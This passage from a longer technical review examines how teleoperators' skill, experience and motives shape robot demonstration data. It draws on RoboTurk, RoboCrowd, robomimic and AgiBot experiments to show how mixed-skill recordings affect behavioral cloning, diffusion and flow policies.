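Session length can also change the ranking. Maniformer measured how long people could work before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions per display. The average was about 62 minutes with a flat screen and 19 minutes with a VR headset. The headset average excludes two sessions, of 3 and 8 minutes, as outliers. Including them would lower it to about 16 minutes. A half-hour user study therefore favors VR more than a full shift of data collection would.

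Removing the robot had a much larger effect than any of these differences. In *Pixel*, the twelve participants also did both tasks with grippers worn on their own hands and a headset that tracked their movements. They tidied the pillows in 8.4 seconds and poured the beads in 6.7 seconds, between 4.2 and 6.2 times as fast as with any form of teleoperation. Times also varied far less between participants, with a standard deviation under 2 seconds, compared with 8.5 to 20.8 seconds for teleoperation. Every participant ranked this method first.

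Part of the speed gain is lost before training because the *Pixel* software slows the recordings to half speed so that the robot can follow them reliably. An 8.4-second demonstration becomes nearly 17 seconds long, which is still less than half the time the fastest teleoperation method took. The wearable system also records only the head and the grippers. If someone braces a door with an elbow while reaching through, the recording omits the elbow, and the door appears to stay open by itself.

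## How much novices, experts and crowd workers differ

People who use the same interface for the same task produce quite different recordings. *SPOT* (2026), a study of how people control a humanoid robot remotely, reports completion times separately for three participants who had used teleoperation or immersive interfaces before and seven who were new to robot teleoperation. The table gives average times in seconds for the three interfaces the participants used, Exo, Ego and SPOT.

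| Task | Exo, experienced | Exo, novice | Ego, experienced | Ego, novice | SPOT, experienced | SPOT, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected drop | 21.3 | 28.1 | 23.9 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Peripheral retrieval | 6.6 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Two-handed retrieval | 9.6 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Light switch | 16.9 | no figure | 15.7 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 12.6 |

Novices took 14% to 61% longer than experienced participants, and their times varied more in every comparison. But novices using SPOT were faster than experienced participants using Ego on all four tasks, which suggests that a better interface can make up for inexperience, at least in speed. The exact ratios are unreliable because only three participants were experienced.

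### Signs of inexperience

In the AgiBot logs described earlier, novices also tended to move one part of the robot at a time. An interface that forces the operator to switch modes has the same effect, but inexperience can cause this pattern even when the controls let all the parts move at once.

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* that novices produce fewer demonstrations than experts and are less consistent between trials. Part of the inconsistency comes from trying a different approach each time, such as gripping a brick from the side in one attempt and from above in the next.

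In *Learning Where it Matters*, Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) measured how an operator's experience affects the trained policy by comparing one experienced operator with one novice, who had only a couple of practice trials. Each made 100 attempts at pressing one LEGO brick onto another and 100 at pushing a box of salt into a tightly packed shelf. The researchers removed the failed attempts, trained the same kind of policy on each person's data and tested each policy 50 times.

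| | Experienced operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a demonstration | 24 s | 27 s |
| Variation in speed (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Failed attempts, LEGO | 30 | 27 |
| Failed attempts, shelf | 22 | 18 |
| Recorded steps, LEGO | 33,000 | 42,000 |
| Recorded steps, shelf | 24,000 | 34,000 |
| Policy success, LEGO | 60% | 22% |
| Policy success, shelf | 38% | 34% |
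| Policy put the object in roughly the right place, LEGO | 88% | 48% |
| Policy put the object in roughly the right place, shelf | 96% | 80% |

The novice failed slightly less often than the expert, so ranking them by success labels would have wrongly put the novice first. The novice's data contained more recorded steps, so a shortage of data can't explain why the LEGO policy trained on it was worse. The novice's demonstrations were longer and less even in speed, and the novice often did the task in different ways. Hausdörfer and colleagues attribute the gap between the policies to these differences, but they did not test each one separately.

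The difference on the LEGO task, 30 successes against 11, is far too large to be chance. On the shelf task, the expert's data led to 19 successes and the novice's to 17, which is no real difference. The policy trained on the expert's data brought the box to the right place more often, 48 times against 40. But the final push was hard to learn from either person's data, and both policies completed it about equally often once the box was in place, so the expert's advantage earlier in the task barely affected the overall success rate.

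The gap might have been larger or smaller with a different novice or expert. Task difficulty also matters a great deal. The expert failed 50 of 100 attempts to fit a fan cover whose parts bend during assembly, and 55 of 100 on a harder version. On the shelf task, the expert failed 22% of attempts, and the novice's failure rates were much closer to that figure.

### How quickly people learn an interface

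An expert at a task may be a beginner with the device. In the eye-surgery study by Hoxha and colleagues, nine of the sixteen participants were surgeons or residents, and seven were novices. Over four trials by hand, the novices improved while the surgeons' and residents' times stayed flat, as expected with a familiar tool. With the robot, both groups improved steeply. A professional cook using a VR controller for the first time is likely to be in the same position as the surgeons, knowing what to do with the pan but not how to make the robot do it.

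Some of what operators learn is specific to the software. *Smooth Operator* (2026) compared several methods of hand retargeting, which converts human hand movements into movements of a robot hand with different proportions. Operators became significantly faster and more successful within a block of trials using one method, but their improvement over the whole session was less clear. Experienced operators may therefore lose some of their skill when the retargeting method is updated, and recordings made just after an update deserve the same caution as a newcomer's.

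Hard tasks leave more room to improve than easy ones. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of people controlled a humanoid to flip an object over and then flip it back. Over four blocks of practice, the median time for the flip-over fell from 81 to 39 seconds. The time for the flip back went from 30 to 22 seconds, with no detectable trend. All eight failures occurred on the flip-over, five of them in the first block.

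The same pair's times also varied widely within a block. The typical variation was a factor of 1.51, so a pair that usually took about 60 seconds would often take from 40 to 90. This variation was larger than the effect of a block of practice, which cut the time by about a quarter, so a single demonstration is a poor guide to someone's skill.

The longest learning curves come from the six AgiBot operators described earlier, in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. They went from 180–400 successful items per effective hour to 790–1,030, or from one item every 9 to 20 seconds to one every 3.5 to 4.6. The fastest operator worked about 2.2 times as fast as the slowest at the start but only about 1.3 times as fast at the end, so an operator who is slow in the first week may just be inexperienced.

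Slow demonstrations can also have too much influence on the policy. At 15 recorded steps per second, a beginner's 20-second demonstration produces 300 state–action pairs, while a practiced user's 4-second demonstration produces 60. Behavioral cloning weights every pair equally, so the beginner's demonstration counts five times as much unless someone corrects for it.

How much of a dataset comes from beginners depends on how long people stay. A hypothetical operator's output climbs steadily from 300 to 900 items an hour over six weeks and then levels off. If the operator stays for six months at constant hours, the first two weeks supply less than 4% of the items, but they supply all of them if the operator quits after two weeks. The six operators in the logs had worked for over a month, so they may not resemble people who leave early.

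These curves measure output. They don't show how a policy trained on data from someone's first week compares with one trained on data from their seventh. The LEGO result suggests the difference could be large, and anyone who stores the operator's hours of practice with each recording could check. Discarding the first few days' data seems reasonable when the operator will stay for months, but it would leave little for a project that depends on short-term workers.

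### RoboTurk: remote workers with phones

Crowdsourcing recruits many people who each contribute a little, instead of training people at length. In *RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018) had remote contractors control a simulated robot arm by moving an iPhone while watching a video stream in a web browser. The researchers chose the phone because ordinary workers were far more likely to own one than a VR system. When eight students sorted objects into bins, they took 90 seconds on average with the phone and 79 with a VR controller, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took 113 seconds with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard.

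The contractors made 3,224 attempts, of which 2,218 (69%) succeeded. Because many people could work at once, the system collected 137.5 hours of data in 22 hours of running time.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning rather than by having them copy the contractors. The policies improved by trial and error and earned a reward only for completing the task. In 90% of practice runs, the simulation started from a random moment in a demonstration, for example with the gripper already holding a can. Without demonstrations, the policies never earned a reward. With 1,000 demonstrations, they averaged 641 out of 1,000 for putting a can in its bin and 775 for fitting a nut on a peg. With ten, they averaged 273 and 663. Results varied greatly between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

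This method uses the states people reached and ignores the actions that got them there. A clumsy approach to the can is almost as useful as a smooth one, because both end with the can in the gripper. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that a crowd's movements are good enough to copy.

A year later, in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues moved the system to three real arms and tried training them to copy the demonstrations. In one week, 54 people working remotely recorded 2,144 demonstrations totaling 111 hours. They used the arms to search for objects in a cluttered bin, stack cups and bowls into a tower, and flatten towels and clothes. Each person had a five-minute tutorial and a supervised one-hour session, and could then continue alone.

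People varied widely in speed but got faster with practice on the search and laundry tasks. The amount they moved the phone sideways, forward and vertically hardly changed, but they turned it more, which suggests that they had learned to use the gripper's orientation. However, continuing after the first hour was optional. If the better operators were more likely to continue, the averages for people with more than ten previous trials would overstate how much people learned.

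Behavioral cloning failed when Mandlekar and colleagues applied it to all the laundry demonstrations. They had some success when they kept only the segments in which the arm moved to a corner of the towel and lifted it. They attributed the failure to the diversity of the demonstrations. One person moved one side of the towel and then pushed the remaining flap open, while another took a corner and dragged the cloth flat. Both methods worked, so variety in a crowd's data doesn't always indicate poor skill.

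### RoboCrowd: café visitors and candy

In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) installed a two-armed ALOHA system near a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card use it. Visitors had not signed up to do any work. They controlled the robot with leader arms from behind a plastic screen. A tablet showed them the controls in under a minute. The tasks involved candy, which visitors could keep if they brought it to a marked area.

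In all, 231 people contributed 817 episodes, or about 3.5 each, compared with about 40 demonstrations per person in the second RoboTurk study. Most of the 817 episodes therefore come from people in their first few minutes with the device.

Mirchandani and colleagues labeled every moment of every episode by task and quality:

- 3: smooth, with no more than two retries
- 2: up to four retries on any one part of the task, or a slight error such as taking more than one candy
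- 1: more than four retries, a change to the scene such as a dropped candy, or a method very different from the experts'
- 0: free play

They then trained policies in three ways: on expert demonstrations alone, on a mix of expert and crowd data, and on that mix followed by further training on expert data only. The crowd data included attempts of any quality. They tested each policy 40 times. No policy completed either of the last two tasks in the table, so those rows give a score out of 100 for the parts each policy completed.

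| Task | Expert data only | Mixed | Mixed, then expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a Hi-Chew (two candy bins) | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Picking up a Tootsie Roll | 42.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Picking up a Hershey's Kiss | 20.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Picking up a Hi-Chew (bin beside a closed bag) | 20.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Filling a cup with jelly beans | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Taking a Hi-Chew from a closed bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

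Adding the crowd data to the expert data made the policy worse on four of the six tasks. Training on the crowd data first and then on expert data beat expert data alone on four. Some gains are too small to trust; the improvement in the first row, for example, is only two extra successes in 40. The jelly bean task is a clear exception, and Mirchandani and colleagues note that visitors' attempts at it were especially diverse.

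The crowd data also helped with a new task, unzipping a bag of tools. A policy trained first on visitors' attempts to open the candy bag and then on 50 expert demonstrations slid the tool bag open in 80% of tests, compared with 60% for a policy trained on the expert demonstrations alone. Visitors' recordings contained some useful behavior missing from the experts' recordings, such as grasping again after a miss. The policies also learned unwanted habits, including picking up several candies at once.

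### Teleoperation as a job

Companies now use paid operators to collect far more data. AgiBot's 207,030 hours are nearly 1,900 times what the second RoboTurk study collected. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a center where 40 trainers, whose average age is just over 20, produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. That is about 500 each, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour shift. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

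A day of such work gives a person more practice than any café visitor got, but workers don't always stay long enough to benefit. The Chinese outlet Dingjiao One (定焦One) interviewed five people in the industry for *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026). One, who recorded household chores with handheld grippers for 120 yuan a day, said many colleagues left after two weeks. This worker had two days of training, but the company later expected newcomers to perform like skilled workers after one day. Another, who had teleoperated a robot for more than six months, described learning things the instructions did not cover, such as which movements go better with the wrist turned the other way.

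Much of the newer crowd work doesn't involve controlling a robot. Gao (2026), in *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场*, reports that Chinese companies increasingly hire part-timers to do chores while wearing cameras. These workers don't have to struggle with a robot arm, but they do have to learn to keep their hands in view. About 93% to 95% of the footage from cheap cameras is valid, compared with close to 100% from a six-camera rig. Companies using the cheap cameras have to train workers in how to move their heads.

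### Skill, effort and motive

People sometimes give poor demonstrations because they are playing with the robot, not because they lack skill. Visitors to RoboCrowd spent 54.2% of their time on the set tasks, 9.6% on the tutorial and 36.1% playing freely. On the first day, when the only set tasks were picking candy out of two bins, play took up 50.7% of their time. One visitor picked up a Tootsie Roll in about three tries, tried to unwrap it with the robot, and only then delivered it. The recording got a 2 for the first half and a 0 for the rest. The unwrapping was a needless detour in a demonstration of delivering candy, but the visitor may have been doing it quite well.

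If an algorithm assumes that this visitor wanted only to deliver the candy, the Boltzmann model can explain the detour only as unreliable choice (a low β). A different reward function is the better explanation, but the recorded motion may not be enough to decide between the two explanations.

Rewards and interest in a challenge both affected how visitors spent their time. The two candy bins were almost equally difficult, but visitors spent twice as long on the Hi-Chews as on the Tootsie Rolls. In a separate survey of 16 people, 81% preferred Hi-Chews. When the same candy was available from an open bin and a closed bag, visitors spent 4.18 times as long on the bag. This figure probably overstates their preference, because each attempt at the bag takes longer.

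The quality scale does not separate these causes. A visitor could get a 1 for retrying often, which suggests a lack of skill, or for using a different arm from the experts, however smoothly they moved. Taking two candies counted as a slight error, though it's a better outcome for someone who gets to keep them. When the policies later picked up several candies at once, they may have been copying visitors who meant to do so.

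The RoboCrowd tutorial comes closer to measuring skill alone, because everyone did the same simple task of touching the table gently with each arm. Visitors who moved smoothly in the tutorial tended to give better demonstrations afterwards, though the relationship was loose. Self-ratings were less useful. Visitors who rated themselves low did have lower average quality, but those who rated themselves high ranged from poor to good. Narayanan and colleagues likewise suggest that novices find it hard to diagnose their own mistakes without feedback.

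The effect of effort is harder to isolate. Visitors who looked at RoboCrowd's leaderboard gave more and better demonstrations, but this may be because the competition made them try harder or because the keenest visitors were the ones who looked. Mirchandani and colleagues let visitors choose whether to look. Showing the leaderboard to a random half of them could distinguish these explanations.

Speed is also a poor measure of skill when the goal is open-ended. In the second RoboTurk study, nearly everyone used the full five minutes to build a tower because they could always try to make it taller. The time people spend controlling a robot can also depend on how cautious they are. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), three operators supervised a robot hanging up mugs and took over when they thought it was about to fail. In the first round, one operator controlled the robot for 34.6% of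 the time and the other two for about 16%. The first may have been slower at making corrections or quicker to step in. All three shares fell over later rounds, but Ai and colleagues retrained the policy after each round, so the robot needed less help and the fall doesn't show that the operators improved.

The worker paid 120 yuan a day had to produce at least three hours of valid footage per shift, with 85% of it passing review, and noticed that some colleagues' careless movements passed anyway. Such a rule gives workers an incentive to do only enough to pass. The company also wanted variety, so workers had to fold different clothes in different rooms and think of a new angle or method for each repetition. They were therefore changing their approach because the company required it, whereas in the LEGO study such changes were a sign of inexperience.

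Even experienced, well-intentioned operators can give flawed demonstrations. The teleoperator with more than six months' experience told Dingjiao One about sometimes accidentally closing the gripper on nothing, and later seeing the trained robot's gripper twitch in the same way. Colleagues who liked to start with their arms slightly above the prescribed position produced a robot that also started too high. These are one person's observations, not a controlled test, but more experience would not necessarily remove such habits, because the operators can complete the task well despite them.

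## What policies learn from demonstrations of mixed skill

A dataset pooled from several operators often contains different actions for nearly the same situation. Some differences come from mistakes, and others from equally good ways of doing the task. Behavioral cloning doesn't distinguish between the two, and it can produce a bad policy even from flawless demonstrations if they differ.

Suppose a gripper has to get past a post. In half of the recordings, one operator passes 10 cm to the left of the post's center. In the other half, another operator passes 10 cm to the right. Let a be the sideways position that the policy aims for, in centimeters, with left as negative. A policy that minimizes squared error picks the value of a that makes

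½ (a + 10)² + ½ (a − 10)²

as small as possible. The expression simplifies to a² + 100, so the best choice is a = 0, and the gripper hits the post head-on. Following either operator exactly would give an error of 200, twice that of the collision. More recordings from the same two people would leave the average where it is. A lopsided mix doesn't help much either: if 70% of the recordings go left, the policy aims 4 cm left of center and still hits any post wider than 8 cm.

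In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four simulated versions of this problem, with 2 to 16 valid routes. The policy that minimized squared error followed the invalid average path in all four and never succeeded. It also failed every time on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways.

An easy partial fix is to minimize the absolute error, which makes the policy predict the median instead of the average. If 70% of the recordings go left, the median lies on the left-hand route. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found that policies generally did better with this loss, and they suggest that predicting the median is the reason.

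Diffusion policies avoid the averaging in another way. They start from random noise, and some noise values can lead left of the post and others right. Flow policies are related and also turn noise into actions, but use a different training rule. With either kind, as the noise changes gradually from a value that leads left to one that leads right, the action has to cross from one side to the other. Unless it crosses abruptly, some noise values lead into the post. Datres and colleagues prove that the smoother the conversion from noise to action is, the fewer widely separated routes a policy can cover. In their simulations, a flow policy succeeded in at least 99% of attempts with two or four routes, but in only 41% to 47% with sixteen.

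A diffusion policy may also use only one of several workable options. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) gives an example in which an object could be grasped in four ways, but ten samples from a conventionally trained policy all approached the same grasp. It attributes this to the usual training data, which pair each observation with a single action. Always passing on the same side is good enough for getting past a post, and one of the policies that Datres and colleagues tested on the tissue task succeeded 85% of the time after learning only one of the two grasps.

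This kind of averaging may be rarer than the example suggests. Datres and colleagues estimated that people took between 1.0 and about 1.2 distinct courses of action from similar situations in five standard simulation benchmarks. Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with regression policies, which output a single best guess, on 28 benchmarks. When both used the same network, they performed about equally well on most tasks. Averaging 64 actions sampled from a flow policy also barely hurt its performance, though it should have if the samples had been split between different courses of action.

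### Pauses, speed and length

Pauses cause trouble when a policy's only input is the current observation, because that input doesn't include how long the robot has been waiting. Suppose an operator hesitates for two seconds before closing the gripper, and the system stores 20 records per second. Forty records then pair an almost unchanging view with the action "stay still", and one pairs the same view with "close". A policy that always takes the most probable action will never close the gripper, because staying still leaves the view unchanged, so the next decision is the same. A regression policy outputs about one forty-first of the closing command.

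A diffusion policy does better only in that it eventually closes the gripper. If it samples one action at a time in proportion to the data, it closes the gripper with a probability of 1/41 at each step, so it waits 40 steps on average, which reproduces the operator's two-second pause. A policy with memory can learn that a long pause is about to end. Predicting a chunk of several future actions also helps, because some chunks extend past the end of the pause.

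Demonstrations can conflict in speed even when operators follow the same path. From the same position, a fast operator might move the gripper 8 cm in the next half second and a slow one 4 cm. The policy receives the same image in both cases, so a policy trained with squared error predicts the average, 6 cm. This is harmless in open space but may be too fast if the slow operator was lining up a plug.

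Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested how much these differences lower a policy's performance. They used GO-1, a large policy pre-trained on AgiBot's recordings. A small model learned to predict the typical speed of motion from the camera images, and software then stretched or shortened each recorded chunk to match. When they did this in both pre-training and task-specific training, the average score over four tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53, where 1 means the robot completed every step. Getting the same gain without this adjustment took 2.5 times as much pre-training data. Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32, and wiping a table improved least, from 0.66 to 0.70.

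AgiBot collected those recordings with skilled operators and strict checks, so differences in speed can harm a policy even when the data includes no novices. The harm is probably greater when novices are included. The correction doesn't change the route, and it doesn't address needless pauses or behavior that can trap the robot in a loop. Shi and colleagues list both problems as unsolved.

Less skilled operators also take longer, which gives a policy trained on their demonstrations more chances to fail. In the robomimic experiment, described below, demonstrations of the same task averaged 185 steps for the best operators and 357 for the worst. A policy with a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step would complete a 185-step task 83% of the time and a 357-step task 70% of the time. Conflicting actions can also raise the chance of a mistake at each step, and the errors then compound,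 as described earlier.

A diffusion policy can still have these problems even though it can represent both routes. If most of the recordings contain a needless detour, the policy is most likely to take the detour.

### The robomimic experiments

Most research on mixed skill begins with Robomimic, a collection of tasks, recordings and training code. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people control simulated robot arms with smartphones, through the RoboTurk system. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each recorded 50 demonstrations per task, giving the multi-human dataset 300 per task. The proficient-human dataset, used for comparison, has 200 by one experienced operator.

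The tasks get harder in order. In Lift, the robot picks up a cube. In Can, it moves a drink can to a bin, and in Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod. The nut-and-peg results from Belkhale and colleagues, described earlier, use the Square recordings. In Transport, two arms clear a bin, take a hammer out of a closed container, pass it from one arm to the other and put it in the bin. Pairs of operators recorded the Transport demonstrations because the task takes two people.

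Mandlekar and colleagues trained six kinds of policy on each dataset:

- BC, plain behavioral cloning from the current observation
- BC-RNN, behavioral cloning with a memory of recent observations
- HBC, which predicts a situation to aim for and then the actions that lead there
- IRIS, which combines a memory with estimates of how valuable different outcomes are
- BCQ and CQL, which use offline reinforcement learning: they receive a reward label for completing the task and try to work out which recorded actions led to it

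The table gives success rates in percent for the three harder tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Can, proficient | Can, multi-human | Square, proficient | Square, multi-human | Transport, proficient | Transport, multi-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 95.3 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| BC-RNN | 100 | 100 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| HBC | 100 | 91.3 | 82.6 | 60.7 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
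| IRIS | 100 | 92.7 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 41.3 | 10.7 |
| BCQ | 88.7 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| CQL | 38.0 | 22.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No method did better on the multi-human data, although that dataset is larger. Lift was too easy to show a difference, except for CQL. Memory helped much more when the data came from several people. On Square, BC-RNN led BC by about 5 points with one operator and by 25 with six. This fits the earlier explanation of pauses, but memory could also help a policy stick to one operator's approach.

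The two datasets differ in size as well as skill, so Mandlekar and colleagues also split the multi-human data into three sets of 100 demonstrations, one for each level of operator skill.

| Method | Can, worse | Can, okay | Can, better | Square, worse | Square, okay | Square, better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 56.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 22.0 | 27.3 | 58.7 |
| BC-RNN | 92.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 39.3 | 45.3 | 66.0 |
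| HBC | 78.7 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 44.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| IRIS | 77.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 60.0 |
| BCQ | 29.3 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 32.0 |

With the number of demonstrations fixed, BC succeeded more than twice as often on Square when trained on the better operators' data as when trained on the worse operators' data. The worse policies even had more recorded steps to learn from, because the worse operators' demonstrations were nearly twice as long. When all three grades are pooled, the worse operators supply 44% of the steps on Square and the better operators 23%, so the slower demonstrations carry more weight in training. Length varies even more between individual recordings. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) drew 40 successful Square demonstrations, half from the best operators and half from the worst, and their lengths ranged from 123 to 1,051 steps.

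A second check used 200 demonstrations per dataset, so dataset size can't explain the differences in success. BC-RNN succeeded on Square 84.0% of the time when trained on the proficient operator's demonstrations. When trained on demonstrations from two of the three skill grades, it succeeded 74.0% (okay and better), 73.3% (worse and better) and 55.3% (worse and okay) of the time. Skill may not be the whole explanation, because the proficient demonstrations came from one person, while each mixed set came from four people with different habits.

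Each grade consists of only two people, so "worse" describes those two rather than novices in general. The success rates are also optimistic because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported the best result, which favors lucky test runs.

Some of their other tests show where mixed skill hurts most. The standard BC-RNN outputs a blend of several possible actions, each with its own probability. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced this with a single best guess, success on multi-human Transport fell by a relative 58%, the best sign in these experiments that operators' conflicting actions do harm. When policies worked from camera images instead of exact object positions, BC-RNN reached 72.0% on Transport with the proficient pair's data but only 42.0% with the multi-human data, a much larger gap than in the table.

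Offline reinforcement learning did badly on mixed data, even though it was expected to do well because its reward labels show which attempts worked. To find out why, Mandlekar and colleagues had one experienced operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions in the Can task, one putting the can in the bin and the other throwing it away. BC-RNN succeeded 70.0% of the time on this mixture and BCQ only 44.7%. A completion reward gives even less help in telling a clean demonstration from a clumsy one when every demonstration succeeds, as in the multi-human data.

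### Newer methods on the same recordings

Pan and colleagues ran current methods on both datasets with three network designs. The table shows their results averaged over the designs, again in percent and with exact object positions as input. The two-step policy predicts an action, then refines it once. It always gives the same output for the same observation, so it can't choose between two routes at random.

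| Method | Can, proficient | Can, multi-human | Square, proficient | Square, multi-human | Transport, proficient | Transport, multi-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 99 | 95 | 92 | 76 | 69 | 34 |
| Two-step | 100 | 96 | 92 | 78 | 68 | 40 |
| Regression | 98 | 93 | 87 | 65 | 50 | 14 |

The flow policies beat regression on the multi-human data but still lost 16 points on Square and half their success rate on Transport. The two-step policy did at least as well as flow on that data. If flow's advantage came from keeping the operators' routes apart, the two-step policy should have done worse. Pan and colleagues credit the combination of the refinement step and noise added during training, which seems to keep actions plausible when the robot strays from the recorded situations.

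Pan and colleagues also tried to remove all human variation from the demonstrations. When trained on human data for Tool Hang, a precise assembly task, flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and regression policies 58%. The team then collected new demonstrations from a trained flow policy that always acted the same way in the same situation. With this data, flow policies succeeded 72% of the time and regression policies 64%. Pan and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that conflicting human actions aren't the cause, but it shrank from 20 points to 8, so conflicts could still account for part of the original gap.

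Results from 2026 on multi-human Square cluster around 80%. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion policies on all 300 demonstrations and got 79.7%. *RoMAN-Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of generative policy, which reached 80% by imitation alone and 85% after offline reinforcement learning. The five-point gain is modest next to the three-point spread between training runs, but it is a clear change from 2021, when offline reinforcement learning did far worse than imitation on this data.

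These figures are only slightly higher than the 78.0% that BC-RNN achieved in 2021, but that comparison understates newer methods' progress on mixed-skill data because scoring has become stricter. Xu and colleagues measured 76.0% for BC-RNN when they took the best result during training, and 67.2% when they tested only the final policy, with more trials.

### AgiBot's detour experiment

These results all count successes, so they don't distinguish a policy that completes the task well from one that completes it badly. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, AgiBot's Maniformer team measured how the robot moved. The robot had to pick up and place a block with its right arm, then do the same with its left. The team trained four versions of π0.5, a large pre-trained policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained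 pauses and detours.

The contaminated demonstrations all completed the task, so a filter that checks only for completion would have kept them. The wrist traveled 33% farther on average than in the clean demonstrations, and the joints moved with about 1.8 times the jerk. The number of pauses longer than 0.3 seconds rose from 1.1 to 1.6 per demonstration. An operator struggling with a slow video link or an awkward control mapping could plausibly produce these flaws.

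| Measure | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk of the trained policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's brief slowdowns per 10 runs | 24.0 | 23.3 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
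| Speed mismatch between the policy's action chunks | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Policy's time to the final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

As contamination rose from 0% to 80%, the average path grew by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and 19.4 cm in the policy. The policy kept about 90% of the extra distance but only about 45% of the extra jerk. This is probably because jerks occur at different times and in different directions in each recording, so they partly cancel out when a model fits all of them, whereas detours are larger and last longer. Smoothness is therefore a poor test of whether a policy has learned flaws from its demonstrations.

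The robot took 29% longer to finish when its policy was trained on the most contaminated data. Its path grew by only 20% and its average speed while moving hardly changed, so the longer path can't explain all of the extra time. The team says the robot also spent more time waiting. Nearly half of the slowdown appeared at 20% contamination, when the policy's jerk had hardly changed. π0.5 plans a new chunk of actions every few moments, and at that level the speed at the start of a new chunk already matched the speed at the end of the previous one less closely. The team suspects, but has not tested, that pauses and corrections in the demonstrations make the right action less certain, so consecutive plans differ.

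The averages also don't show whether the robot made a small detour every time or a full one in most runs. π0.5 is a flow policy and could do either. The experiment covers one task and one model, and the team warns that some of its experiments on data quality used a single training run. Path length rose steadily across all four mixtures, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 90% figure may not hold for other tasks.

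### The case for keeping imperfect data

Discarding clumsy demonstrations also leaves less data, so it won't necessarily improve a policy. In the robomimic experiments, adding the worse operators' 100 Square demonstrations to the better operators' 100 raised BC-RNN's success rate by about 7 points. Adding the okay operators' 100 instead raised it by 8, so the quality of the extra data hardly mattered. But adding the worse operators' data to the better operators' lowered plain BC's success rate by 12 points. Whether imperfect data help seems to depend on the learning method.

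Xu and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with diffusion policies. They used various methods to select a quarter, half or three quarters of the 300 multi-human demonstrations, and compared policies trained on these selections with policies trained on random selections of the same size or on all 300. The table shows some of the results for Square.

| Demonstrations kept | Shortest | Random |
|---|---|---|
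| 75 | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 225 | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Of the 75 shortest demonstrations, 60 came from better operators and three from worse ones, but a policy trained on them did no better than one trained on a random 75. The shortest demonstrations may also come from the easiest starting positions, leaving the harder ones uncovered. Training on the shortest 150 gave a higher success rate than training on a random 150, but training on all 300 gave a higher rate than either. After Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no subset chosen by any method significantly outperformed the full dataset on Can or Square. Selection could still be useful, because the results are uncertain enough to allow an improvement of several points.

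The researchers nearly reported a large gain from filtering because they first scored each training run by its best result during training. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the final policies from the same runs with more trials, the full dataset scored 80.5% and the selection 79.5%. Earlier claims that filtering helps deserve some suspicion if they rely on the best result during training.

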